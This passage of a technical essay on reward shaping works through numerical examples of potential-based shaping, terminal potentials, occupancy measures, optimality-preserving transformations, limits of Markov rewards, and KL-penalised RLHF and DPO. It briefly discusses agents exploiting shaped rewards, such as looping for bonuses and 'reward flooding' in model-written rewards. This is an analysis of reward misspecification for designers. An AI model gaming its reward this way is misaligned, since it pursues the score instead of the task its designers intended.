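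In the chain, let Middle have a potential of 3 and the other two states 0. The step from Start to Middle now earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and leaving Middle subtracts 3 from the reward, whichever way the agent goes. A loop earns 2.7 and then loses 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so looping is worth 0 again. Finishing is worth 2.7 + 0.9 × (10 − 3) = 9.

| Addition to the reward | Start to Middle | Middle to Start | Middle to Goal | Looping forever | Finishing |
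|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| bonus of 3 for reaching Middle | 3 | 0 | 10 | 15.8 | 12 |
| potential of 3 at Middle | 2.7 | −3 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| potentials of 9 at Start and 10 at Middle | 0 | −1.9 | 0 | −9 | 0 |

The potentials in the last row are the values of the best policy from each state. As Klassen notes, this choice makes the best achievable return zero everywhere. The reward for reaching Goal is gone, and all that remains is a penalty of 1.9 for turning back. Both reward functions still rank every policy in the same order, and finishing beats looping by 9 in each, although someone reading them side by side would probably say that one describes an agent that wants to get somewhere and the other an agent that dislikes retreating.

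Shaping preserves the whole ranking, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. It also leaves the behaviour of some agents that don't maximise unchanged. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so an agent that applies the Boltzmann rule to those values chooses exactly as before. However, shaping may change the choices of a satisficer with a fixed threshold. At Middle, assuming the best play afterwards, going on is worth 10 and going back is worth 8.1, so a satisficer with a threshold of 6 picks between them at random. With the potential of 3, the values become 7 and 5.1, and it always goes on.

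The discount factor in F has to be the one the agent uses. Parr mentions that in practice people sometimes leave it out and add Φ(s′) − Φ(s). With a potential of 3 at Middle, looping is then worth about 1.6 and finishing 9.3, so finishing is still better. With a potential of 30, looping is worth 15.8 and finishing 12. These are the same values as with the plain bonus of 3, because leaving out γ adds a reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) on each arrival, which here is 0.1 × 30 = 3. With the correct factor, looping would never be the better choice, however large the potential at Middle.

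### What the converse rules out

The course notes *Inverse RL* state the other half of the theorem, which is that if F is not of the potential form, there exist transition probabilities and a reward function for which no policy that is optimal after adding F was optimal before. Such an F can still leave the best policy unchanged in the designer's own task. For example, a bonus of 1 for each step from Start to Middle isn't a potential difference, but it makes looping worth 5.3 and finishing 10, so the agent still finishes. If the reward at Goal is reduced from 10 to 4, the same bonus makes looping worth 5.3 and finishing 4.6, so the agent loops. Without the bonus, the agent would still finish, because finishing would be worth 3.6 and looping 0.

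So whether the bonus of 1 changes the best policy depends on the reward function, while potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged for every reward function. Ng and colleagues warn in their abstract that other changes may give suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". A designer who knows the environment exactly therefore has more harmless changes to choose from.

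The reasoning behind the converse is not hard to follow in outline. Suppose F pays different discounted totals on two endless routes from the same state, say 1 more on route A than on route B. Choose an environment in which the agent can take either, and an original reward that pays 0.5 more on B. Before the addition B is better, and after it A is. An addition that never does this must therefore pay the same total, C(s), on every route from s. The first step of a route then has to pay the difference between that total and the discounted total from the next state:

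F(s, a, s′) = C(s) − γC(s′).

This is potential shaping with Φ = −C. Jenner and colleagues call reward functions with this property conservative, after the force fields in physics for which the work done along a path depends only on its endpoints.

The 1999 version of the converse assumed that the designer knew nothing about the environment, so any action in any state might lead anywhere. It left open whether partial knowledge, such as knowing that an agent in a grid can't teleport, would let the designer safely add other kinds of reward. Jenner and colleagues show that it usually doesn't. Bounded potential shaping is still the only addition that is always safe, provided that wherever two next states are possible, the agent might have a separate action leading to each. Both the grid and the chain meet this condition.

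### Tasks that end

The proof that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy relied on γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinking to zero. In a task that stops after N steps, this term remains, and the agent can change it because its actions affect when the task stops and in which state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for the first ending and 100 + 10γ for the second. The agent therefore picks the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

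The solution is to give every terminal state a potential of zero. The last step then cancels the shaping reward the agent has accumulated. Goal's potential was zero in the chain, which is why finishing kept its value of 9. Switching shaping off for the last step, as Grześ had suggested in earlier work, would let the agent keep the shaping reward it received for reaching the second-to-last state. In the chain, finishing would then be worth 2.7 + 9 = 11.7. This is harmless with a single ending, but with several endings the agent could prefer the one whose preceding state has the highest potential.

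Ng and colleagues left the shaping reward undefined in goal states because an agent takes no actions there. But the goal's potential also enters the reward for the step into the goal, and their condition didn't cover this. A non-zero goal potential is sometimes harmless. In Klassen's example, a row of states has potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal after them also has 9. There is no discounting, and every policy eventually reaches the same final state, so the goal's potential adds 9 to the total reward of every policy. With discounting, the amount added would depend on how long the agent took to reach the goal.

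Many training programs also stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. Grześ points out that the state in which this happens counts as terminal for that trajectory, though it can keep its usual potential in others. Suppose episodes in the chain stop after three steps and Middle has a potential of 20. An agent that goes to Middle, back to Start and to Middle again ends with a total of 0.9³ × 20 ≈ 14.6, which is more than the 9 it would get for finishing. Setting the potential to zero at the cut-off reduces that total to 0.

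The condition that the potential is zero at the end matters for groups of agents too. Grześ considers a game in which two agents share a reward of 10 if they coordinate, lose 10 if they try and fail, and get 9 if the first agent takes a safe route instead. Shaping that meets the condition preserves the game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own. If there is no discounting and the failed attempt ends in a state with a potential of 25, both agents get 15 for failing, and deliberately failing to coordinate becomes an equilibrium.

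### The same reward for every step

Adding a constant to every reward is harmless in an endless task, just as adding a constant to every utility is. A constant c per step adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. If someone adds 2 to the score of each drink at the machine, always taking coffee is worth 120 instead of 100, and always taking tea is worth 80 instead of 60.

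If the agent can end the task, it partly controls the number of steps, so adding a positive constant to each step's reward encourages it to keep going. Adding 2 per step in the chain makes looping worth 2/0.1 = 20 and finishing worth 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8, so the agent never finishes. Any constant above 10/9 has this effect. A penalty per step encourages the agent to finish sooner, which is often what a designer wants, but it can also make the agent prefer a bad ending. If Start had an exit that ended the task immediately with no reward, a penalty of more than 10 per step would make the agent take it.

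Adding a constant reward changes the best policy here because it violates the terminal condition. Adding c at every step is the same as potential shaping in which every state has the potential −c/(1 − γ), which is −20 for c = 2. Goal then also has a potential of −20, but it should have zero. Setting it to zero raises the addition on the last step from 2 to 20, which makes finishing worth 2 + 0.9 × 30 = 29. That is 9 more than looping, as in the original task. Since 20 is also the discounted total of 2 per step forever, a designer can get the same result by continuing to add 2 per step after the agent reaches Goal.

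### Potentials that change during training

Designers rarely know good potentials in advance, so many programs estimate them while the agent learns. Some researchers thought that the potential had to settle down before the agent could. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved otherwise. If the agent arrives at s at time t and at s′ at time t′, the addition has to be

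F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t).

Each state's potential is evaluated at the time the agent arrives there. The intermediate potentials then cancel as before, and the return changes only by the first state's initial potential. Devlin and Kudenko also ran agents with random potentials that never converged, and the guarantee held.

The time stamps are easy to get wrong. Suppose Middle's potential is 3 whenever the agent arrives but has dropped to 0 by the time it leaves, and the program looks up both potentials at each step. The agent receives 2.7 for arriving and loses nothing for leaving. It therefore loops, because looping is worth 2.7/0.19 ≈ 14.2 and finishing is worth only 11.7. If the program had stored the 3 on arrival and subtracted it on departure, looping would have been worth 0.

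*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods that adapt rewards during training, from fixed schedules to human feedback and rewards from large pretrained models. The framework separates methods that add to the task reward from methods that replace it, which matters because the cancelling argument applies only to additions. The paper also examines when the guarantees still hold with modern training techniques such as the replay buffer, a store of past steps that the learner goes through repeatedly. If the potential has changed since the program stored a step, the stored reward is out of date, and the learner may mix steps shaped by different potentials.

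Normalising rewards is also common. Dividing them all by the same positive number does not change the best policy, but subtracting their average changes the reward by a constant at each step, which has the effects described above in any task that can end. Bahrpeyma regards the relation between how fast the shaping adapts and how stable the learner remains as an open question.

### Language models as designers and as learners

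A potential can be badly wrong without changing the best policy, so shaping is an attractive use for unreliable judges. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) ask a small vision-language model which of two images from a robot's task is closer to the goal, then fit a scoring function to the answers. An earlier method used such a score directly as the reward, so errors in the labels could change the robot's objective. Müller and Kudenko use it as a potential, where errors affect only how quickly the robot learns. They set the potential to zero in terminal states and keep it below 0.9 elsewhere, so that with a goal reward of 1, the step into the goal always has a positive reward. When the potential changes, they recompute the rewards in the replay buffer so that the robot doesn't learn from a mix of old and new versions.

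Language models can also be the agents. They write a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and every response ends, so the terminal condition applies directly. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate how much of a response is still to come, and propose using its output as a potential for policy-invariant shaping. They assign a reward of −(1 − γ) to each token before the end, so a response with n tokens left has a return of −(1 − γⁿ). This return is 0 when no tokens are left, so the exact value function meets the terminal condition.

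The trained network can't produce the required final value of zero on its own, because its last layer keeps the output strictly between −1 and 0. Its training loss also leaves out the final position. To guarantee that the best policy stays the same, a developer has to overwrite the last value with zero and use the same discount factor in the main training and the shaping term. If the main training doesn't discount but the shaping term keeps the network's own γ, an accurate network will add an average reward of 1 − γ per token on the kind of responses it learned from, which rewards longer responses.

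With both details right, the shaping adds the same total to every response to a given prompt. It may help a model learn, but it can't make a short correct answer better than a long one. The per-token penalty from which the network learned would do that if a developer used it as a reward, because a constant penalty adds up to more over a longer response. A developer who wants the best policy to be brief therefore needs the penalty itself. Zhang and colleagues leave reinforcement learning with their network to future work, so there is no experiment yet on how the shaping behaves in training.

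Other rewards for reasoning don't have the potential form. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to score how well organised and economical a model's reasoning is. They train it only on reasoning that led to correct answers, to keep its score separate from the reward for correctness. But if a developer adds the score to the correctness reward when the response ends, it acts like a nonzero terminal potential, so the proof that potential-based rewards preserve the best policy doesn't apply. Two correct responses that used to earn the same reward can now earn different rewards, and if the scores vary by more than the reward for a correct answer, a well-organised wrong answer can earn more than a poorly organised correct one. Changing how the model reasons is presumably the purpose, and the paper reports gains of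 up to 3.9% from using the scores in training.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, asked a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write reward functions for agents in small grid worlds. Its code did not have to follow the potential form, and some of it included extra terms, such as penalties for standing still. They trained agents with ten random seeds in each condition. In a room where agents had to get past a strip of lava, they reached the goal in 64.4% of episodes without shaping and 38.2% with a reward function the model wrote in a single attempt. In a small room with a key and a locked door, success fell from 99.8% to 85.3%. The results varied a lot between seeds, most of all for the model-written rewards in the room with the key.

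One of the two common faults was that the language model misunderstood the information the environment provided. The other was what Wang and colleagues call reward flooding, in which the agent accumulates bonuses without completing the task, as the bicycle did. A bonus that the agent can collect only once prevents this accumulation but can still change the best policy. If the chain had a direct exit from Start worth 11, the agent would take it rather than finish for 9. A single bonus of 3 at Middle would raise the value of finishing to 12, so the agent would finish instead.

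Shaping without the guarantee didn't always lower success. In a larger room with a key and a door, agents without shaping succeeded in only 2.3% of episodes. When the language model could revise its reward function using the results of short training runs, success rose to 97.6%. All these figures describe trained agents, so a low success rate could mean that the bonus changed the best policy, or only that it made the best policy harder to find.

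## Every inert change in a known environment

Potential shaping preserves the best policy in every environment, but a designer who knows the environment can change far more of the reward without changing what the agent does. For a finite MDP, we can describe all of these changes exactly, because a policy's expected return depends only on the rewards and on how often the policy takes each action in each state.

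### Return as a weighted count

In one example, a robot starts in a kitchen, and the only other room is a hall. At each step it either stays where it is or moves to the other room. It gets a reward of 1 for staying in the kitchen, 3 for staying in the hall and 0 for moving, and its discount factor is 0.5.

The *occupancy measure* η of a policy lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, counting later steps for less:

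η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ × (probability of being in s and taking a at step t).

If the robot goes to the hall and stays there, leaving the kitchen counts 1, and staying in the hall counts 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1. If it keeps moving back and forth, leaving the kitchen counts 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + … = 4/3, and leaving the hall counts half as much.

| Policy | Stay in kitchen | Leave kitchen | Stay in hall | Leave hall | Expected return |
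|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Go to the hall and stay | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Keep moving | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |

The return is the sum, over all states and actions, of each count times the reward for that state and action. This is the inner product of the occupancy measure and the reward, J(π) = Σ η(s, a)R(s, a).

Each row of counts is a point in a four-dimensional space. Randomised policies fill in the triangle between these three points, and the reward function is a linear function on that triangle, as *STARC* (2023) describes. Adding F to the reward preserves all differences in return exactly when F has zero inner product with every difference between two occupancy measures.

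### Which directions are inert

We can find these directions from a balance that every policy has to keep. An agent can act in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there, so for each state s′,

Σₐ η(s′, a) = μ₀(s′) + γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) η(s, a),

where the sum on the right runs over all states s and actions a. Now take two policies, and let d be the difference between their occupancy measures. The starting probabilities μ₀ cancel, which leaves

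Σₐ d(s′, a) − γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) d(s, a) = 0.

There is one such equation for each state. Multiply each by −Φ(s′), for any numbers Φ we like, and add them all up. Collecting the terms in d(s, a) gives

Σ d(s, a) × [γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a)Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] = 0.

The bracketed term is the average reward that potential shaping adds when the agent takes action a in state s. Potential shaping is therefore orthogonal to the difference between any two occupancy measures.

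Counting dimensions shows that no other direction is inert. A policy has |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, since the probabilities in each state add up to 1. If a policy takes every action with some probability, we can recover it from its occupancy measure by dividing η(s, a) by its sum over all actions in s. Different such policies therefore have different occupancy measures, and by a standard theorem in topology these measures vary in |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. The balance equations allow exactly that many dimensions, so any direction other than potential shaping changes the difference in return between some pair of policies. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves this for environments in which the agent can reach every state.

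With 100 states and 4 actions, a reward function of state and action has 400 numbers. Changes in 100 dimensions are inert for the ranking of policies, which leaves 300 dimensions that can affect it. Multiplying the reward by a positive number also preserves the ranking, so only the reward's direction within those 300 dimensions matters. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when the angle between their projections onto this 300-dimensional space is zero.

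The robot has four reward numbers, and two of the four dimensions are inert. One of the other two only sets the scale, which leaves a single ratio, (2 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 2/3. Staying in the kitchen is therefore two thirds of the way from the worst policy to the best, so it is exactly as good as a lottery with a two-thirds chance of going to the hall and staying there and a one-third chance of moving forever. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem recovers the same kind of ratio from choices between gambles. The drinks machine has one state, so its only inert dimension is adding a constant to every score.

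If the agent can't reach some states, their rewards are inert too. With ten unreachable states out of 100, all 40 of their reward numbers can change without affecting the ranking of policies, so 130 of the 400 dimensions are inert in total. A different starting state can change how a given reward function ranks policies, but Skalse and Abate note in their 2024 paper on partial identifiability that it never changes whether two reward functions agree on the ranking, as long as every state remains reachable.

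Some algorithms use inert changes to the reward to solve the problem. In the kitchen, the robot gets an immediate reward of 1 for staying and 0 for leaving, although leaving is better in the long run. If we shape with the best achievable returns as potentials, 3 in the kitchen and 6 in the hall, the four rewards become −0.5, 0, 0 and −4.5, in the order of the table. The action with the highest immediate reward is now the best action in both rooms. Reward-balancing methods adjust the reward step by step until this holds in every state. Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano (2026) analyse these adjustments in *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* as a group acting on the space of reward functions. Each set of equivalent rewards is then an orbit, the set of rewards that the group can reach from any one of them.

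### Rewards that depend on the next state

So far the reward has depended only on the state and the action. If it also depends on the next state, as in R(s, a, s′), many more changes are inert. Suppose the unmarked cup from the drinks machine, which is equally likely to contain coffee or water, gives a reward of 10 for coffee and 0 for water. Every policy keeps the same expected return if the reward is instead 5 for either drink, 1,000 for coffee and −990 for water, or 0 for coffee and 10 for water.

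Skalse and colleagues use the term *S′-redistribution* for any change to R(s, a, s′) that keeps the expected reward over next states the same for each state and action. This includes any change to the reward for a transition that can't happen.

They prove that a policy's Q-function leaves exactly this freedom. The Q-function gives the expected return from taking an action in a state and then following the policy. The average reward for an action is its Q-value minus γ times the average Q-value at the next step, so the Q-function and these averages determine each other. The same holds for the Q-function of the best policy. Potential shaping isn't part of this freedom, because it shifts the Q-values.

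With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward now has 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 numbers, of which only 400 averages matter. Potential shaping accounts for 100 dimensions of those averages, so 39,700 dimensions are inert for the ranking of policies, and the same 300 as before are not. This count assumes that the agent cares only about expected return. An agent that refused to risk a loss would treat a cup that gives a reward of 1,000 or −990 differently from one that always gives 5.

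### Keeping only the best policy

Many more changes are inert if we want to preserve only the optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues describe all of them with what they call *optimality-preserving transformations*. A new reward function R₂ comes from R₁ by such a transformation if some function Ψ, which gives a number to each state, satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is optimal in s under R₁. E stands for the average over the next state S′.

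We can use the definition to construct rewards. We first choose any number Ψ(s) for each state s. We then set the average reward for each optimal action to Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(S′)], and the average reward for each other action to any number below the value of that expression for that action.

The recipe works because Ψ(s) is the best achievable return from state s under the new reward. In every state, the maximum of E[R₂ + γΨ(S′)] over actions is Ψ(s). This is the Bellman optimality equation, which only one function satisfies. The actions that reach this maximum are optimal under the new reward, and they are the same actions that were optimal under the old one. Conversely, if two reward functions have the same optimal actions, the condition holds when Ψ is the best achievable return under R₂.

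The robot's optimal actions are to leave the kitchen and to stay in the hall. If Ψ is 5 for the kitchen and −8 for the hall, leaving the kitchen must have a reward of 5 − 0.5 × (−8) = 9, and staying in the hall must have a reward of −8 + 4 = −4. Staying in the kitchen can have any reward below 2.5, and leaving the hall can have any reward below −10.5.

| Reward function | Stay in kitchen | Leave kitchen | Stay in hall | Leave hall | Return: kitchen | Return: hall | Return: keep moving |
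|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Potential of 4 in the hall | 1 | 2 | 1 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| New Ψ (5 and −8) | 2 | 9 | −4 | −11 | 4 | 5 | 4.67 |

The last reward function penalises the robot for every step it spends in the hall, but the best policy is still to go there and stay. The other two policies have swapped places, so this change isn't inert for the whole ranking.

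When each state has only one optimal action, Ψ has |S| free values and the shortfalls of the other actions have |S|(|A| − 1) more, which together equal the number of average rewards. With 100 states and 4 actions, any small enough change to the 400 averages is therefore inert, but apart from rescaling, only changes in 100 dimensions preserve the ranking. If actions tie for optimal in a state, some small changes are not inert, because they break the tie.

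If we change one of the robot's original rewards at a time, the reward for staying in the kitchen is inert below 1.5, and the reward for leaving the hall is inert below 4.5. The reward for leaving the kitchen is inert only between −1 and 9. Leaving is already the best thing to do there, but raising its reward above 9 still changes the robot's behaviour, because the robot then keeps going back to the kitchen so that it can leave again.

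Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal policy that takes every optimal action with positive probability determines the reward up to these transformations and no further. The full set of optimal policies gives the same information. This information consists only of which actions are optimal in each state, so it sorts reward functions into finitely many groups. There are nine groups for the robot and 15¹⁰⁰ for an environment with 100 states and 4 actions. Both environments have infinitely many possible rankings of policies.

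### One environment or all of them

These transformations use the environment's transition probabilities, so they can fail when the environment changes. Suppose the door between the rooms jams while the robot is in the kitchen, so trying to leave keeps it there. The robot stays put under the original reward and gets a reward of 1 per step, but it pushes at the door forever under the reward built from the new Ψ, because trying to leave gives a reward of 9.

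The row with a potential of 4 in the hall also fails, even though potential shaping is safe in every environment. Shaping gives a reward of 0.5 × 4 = 2 for *arriving* in the hall, but the table gives it for *trying to leave* the kitchen. This substitution is an S′-redistribution, and it is valid only while the door works. If the reward depends on the room the robot actually reaches, pushing at a jammed door gives no reward, and the robot stays put as before.

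Jenner and colleagues confirmed that when the transition probabilities are unknown, only potential shaping is guaranteed to be inert for every reward function. It covers 100 of the 40,000 dimensions of a reward that depends on the next state. Knowing the transition probabilities raises the number of inert dimensions for the ranking from 100 to 39,700. If the reward may depend only on the state, shaping can only add a constant, because γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is the same for every next state only when all states have the same potential. This agrees with Amin and Singh's result for such rewards.

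A designer may also be unable to find one reward function that works in several environments. Abel and colleagues prove that, for some tasks, a suitable reward function exists for each environment separately, but no single one works in all of them.

### Preferences over lotteries of trajectories

We can also treat whole trajectories as the outcomes in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, with the return as their utility. Preferences over all lotteries of trajectories then determine the return up to a positive affine transformation. Skalse and colleagues show that these preferences determine the reward function except for positive scaling, potential shaping that gives every possible starting state the same potential, and the rewards of transitions the agent can never reach.

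Multiplying the return by a positive number is the same as multiplying the reward by it. Adding a constant to the return corresponds to potential shaping. If two reward functions give returns that always differ by k, their returns from any reachable state onwards differ by an amount that depends only on that state. These amounts are the potentials, as in the converse of the shaping theorem, and the potential of any starting state is k.

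The condition on starting states is new, because an agent can't choose where it starts, but a lottery can compare trajectories with different starts. If the robot may start in either room, the original reward makes a trajectory that stays in the hall worth 6 and one that stays in the kitchen worth 2. Adding a potential of 4 in the hall makes both worth 2. The ranking of policies stays the same, but an observer comparing the two trajectories would no longer rate the one in the hall higher.

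S′-redistribution is no longer harmless either, because the observer can now ask about getting coffee from the cup with certainty or with a probability of 60%, even though the machine only gives it 50% of the time. Changing the rewards to 0 for coffee and 10 for water reverses the answers. With a single starting state and every transition reachable, these preferences leave only the scale and 100 of the 40,000 dimensions undetermined.

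### Requirements that no reward function expresses

Return is linear in the occupancy measure, which also limits what a reward function can express. All the reward functions here are Markov, meaning the reward for a step doesn't depend on what the agent did earlier. Abel and colleagues found sets of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can make optimal while making every other policy worse. In one of their examples, the acceptable policies are those in which an agent in a grid always moves in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

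A circular corridor with four squares shows why this is impossible. The agent may always go left or always go right, but it must never turn back. If an agent tosses a coin at the start to choose a direction and keeps going that way, its occupancy measure and return are both halfway between those of the two acceptable policies.

A second agent has no memory and picks a direction at random on every square. On the starting square and the one opposite, it goes either way with equal probability. On the other two squares, it continues away from the start 80% of the time and turns back 20% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.5, this agent has the same occupancy measure as the one that tossed a coin. Every Markov reward therefore gives them the same return, although the second agent often turns back and the first never does. Since that return is halfway between the returns of always going left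 and always going right, no Markov reward can rank both of those policies above every policy that turns back.

If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both directions are optimal on every square, because each policy visits all four squares. Every policy is therefore optimal, including one that reverses at each step. Skalse and Abate (2024) give the general condition in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. A set of policies can be the full set of optimal policies only if it contains every policy that picks from some list of permitted actions in each state. Such a list can't allow both directions and also require the agent to keep to one.

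The designer could avoid the problem by adding the direction of the last move to the state and penalising a change of direction. This changes the environment's description as well as its reward.

Another of Abel and colleagues' examples asks for a particular action in a state the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) handles this by starting from preferences over sequences of states and actions instead of policies. Two policies that differ only in an unreachable state produce the same sequences, so neither can be preferred to the other. I don't think this helps with the corridor, because a sequence with a turn in it differs from one without. To write utility as a sum, Bradley needed preferences about one part never to depend on the other parts, and the preference for consistency violates that condition.

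Abel and colleagues also give an efficient test of whether a requirement is expressible in a known environment. They compute the occupancy measures of the acceptable policies and of all policies that differ from one of them by a single action. Each comparison of returns is then a linear condition on the unknown rewards, and a linear program either finds a reward function that meets all the conditions or shows that none exists. They applied the test to 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets were not expressible, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

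Using several reward functions at once partly helps. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that such a combination can always single out a given set of deterministic policies. But if each reward function only sets a minimum return, the random agent in the corridor is still accepted, because it meets every minimum that both acceptable policies meet.

A designer may also want to combine several rewards into one. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several others only if a weighted sum of them does. For example, a single reward can't generally rank policies by whichever of two rewards they do worse on. If one policy earns 10 and 0 and another earns 0 and 10, each has a worst score of 0, while an even mixture of the two has a worst score of 5. A single reward would rank the mixture between the two policies or level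 with both, so it can't rank the mixture above them.

Markov rewards are similarly limited in expressing risk aversion. Someone might prefer a policy that always earns 5 to one that earns 11 or nothing with equal probability. For a single choice, using the square root of each payoff as its utility produces this preference. But when rewards build up over many steps, the square root of the total is generally not a discounted sum of rewards for the separate steps. Skalse and Abate show that, in general, another Markov reward can produce an increasing transformation of the return only if that transformation is affine.

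## When the size and zero point of a reward matter

In every result about optimal policies so far, multiplying the whole reward by a positive number did not change the best policy. It usually does when language models are trained on human feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer fits a reward model to people's comparisons of responses, then trains the language model to score well on it. The developer also penalises the language model for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually the same model before this stage of training. When the strength of the penalty is fixed, the size of the reward determines how far the best policy moves from the reference policy.

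### Reward against a penalty

The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a prompt x and responses y,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

It is zero when the two policies agree on the prompt and positive otherwise. The objective is the expected reward minus β times this divergence, where β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

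π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a proof that needs no calculus. If we take logarithms in the formula for π* and rearrange, we get

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Putting this in place of the reward turns the objective into

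β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

The policy has no effect on the first term, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π = π*. If the reference policy gives every response the same probability, π* is the softmax (or Boltzmann) rule from the drinks machine example, with β as the temperature.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with rewards of 2 and 1, β is 1, and the reference policy gives them equal probability. The better response then has a probability of e²/(e² + e) = 0.73. Doubling the rewards raises this to e⁴/(e⁴ + e²) = 0.88. Adding 5 to both rewards multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by e⁵, so the probability stays at 0.73.

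| Rewards (better, worse) | Probability of the better response, even reference | Probability of the better response, reference gives it 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 7, 6 | 73% | 23% |
| 4, 2 | 88% | 45% |
| 6, 3 | 95% | 69% |

In the last column, the reward's scale determines which response the model usually gives. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the formula in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two responses' probabilities. The log-odds under the best policy equal the log-odds under the reference policy plus the reward gap divided by β. If the reference policy gives the better response a probability of 10% and the other 90%, the log-odds start at log(1/9), or about −2.2, so the better response becomes more likely than the other only when the reward gap exceeds about 2.2 times β.

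Only the ratio r/β appears in the formula, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the reference policy as a prior belief and exp(r/β) as evidence about which responses are good. Doubling the reward squares that factor, as if the model had seen the same evidence twice. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would be undesirable even with a perfect reward, because people want a language model to produce varied text.

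Increasing the reward scale doesn't change the relative probabilities of responses with equal rewards. Suppose a maths problem has two correct solutions that both earn 1, and the reference policy produces one of them 30 times as often as the other. The best policy keeps this 30-to-1 ratio at every scale and every β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) traces the loss of variety in trained models partly to this effect, since the distribution that maximises the objective is itself narrow. It proposes rescaling rewards so that all the high-scoring regions get substantial probability. In the example, the rarer solution would need an extra reward of β log 30, or about 3.4β, to become as likely as the common one.

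A large reward scale can also reduce the variety of a network's answers when the network can't represent the best policy exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 1 for valid answers and 0 for the rest. As β shrinks, any advantage in the rate of valid answers eventually outweighs closeness to the reference policy. The easiest way for a network to give valid answers almost every time is to repeat a few it has mastered, so the paper predicts that training will drift towards such repetition. It doesn't give a value of β at which the drift begins.

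### Offsets that depend only on the prompt

The 5 in the example could be different for every prompt. Adding f(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so the factor cancels. In MDP terms, the prompt is the starting state, which the model doesn't choose.

Human comparisons don't reveal the offset either. Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ is

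σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Adding f(x) to both rewards leaves their difference unchanged, so the data can't determine f(x), and the best policy doesn't depend on it.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this coincidence to remove the reward model from training. They start from the rearranged formula, in which the reward is β log(π*/π_ref) plus β log Z(x). The second term is the awkward one, because computing Z(x) means summing over every possible response, but it depends only on the prompt. In a comparison between two responses it cancels, which leaves

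σ(β log(π*(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π*(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x))).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model until the reward β log(π/π_ref) predicts people's choices as well as possible. Rafailov and colleagues prove that using this form loses no generality, because each group of rewards that differ only by a prompt-dependent offset contains exactly one reward of that form, which is the one DPO picks. On a summarisation task, an automated judge preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with a separate reward model.

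In DPO, adding a constant to every reward has no effect, but the scale of the rewards still matters. That scale is set by how consistently people choose one response over another. If they choose the better response 73% of the time, the reward gap under the Bradley–Terry model is 1. If the reference policy is equally likely to give either response, the trained model would also give the better one 73% of the time with β = 1, and 88% of the time with β = 0.5.

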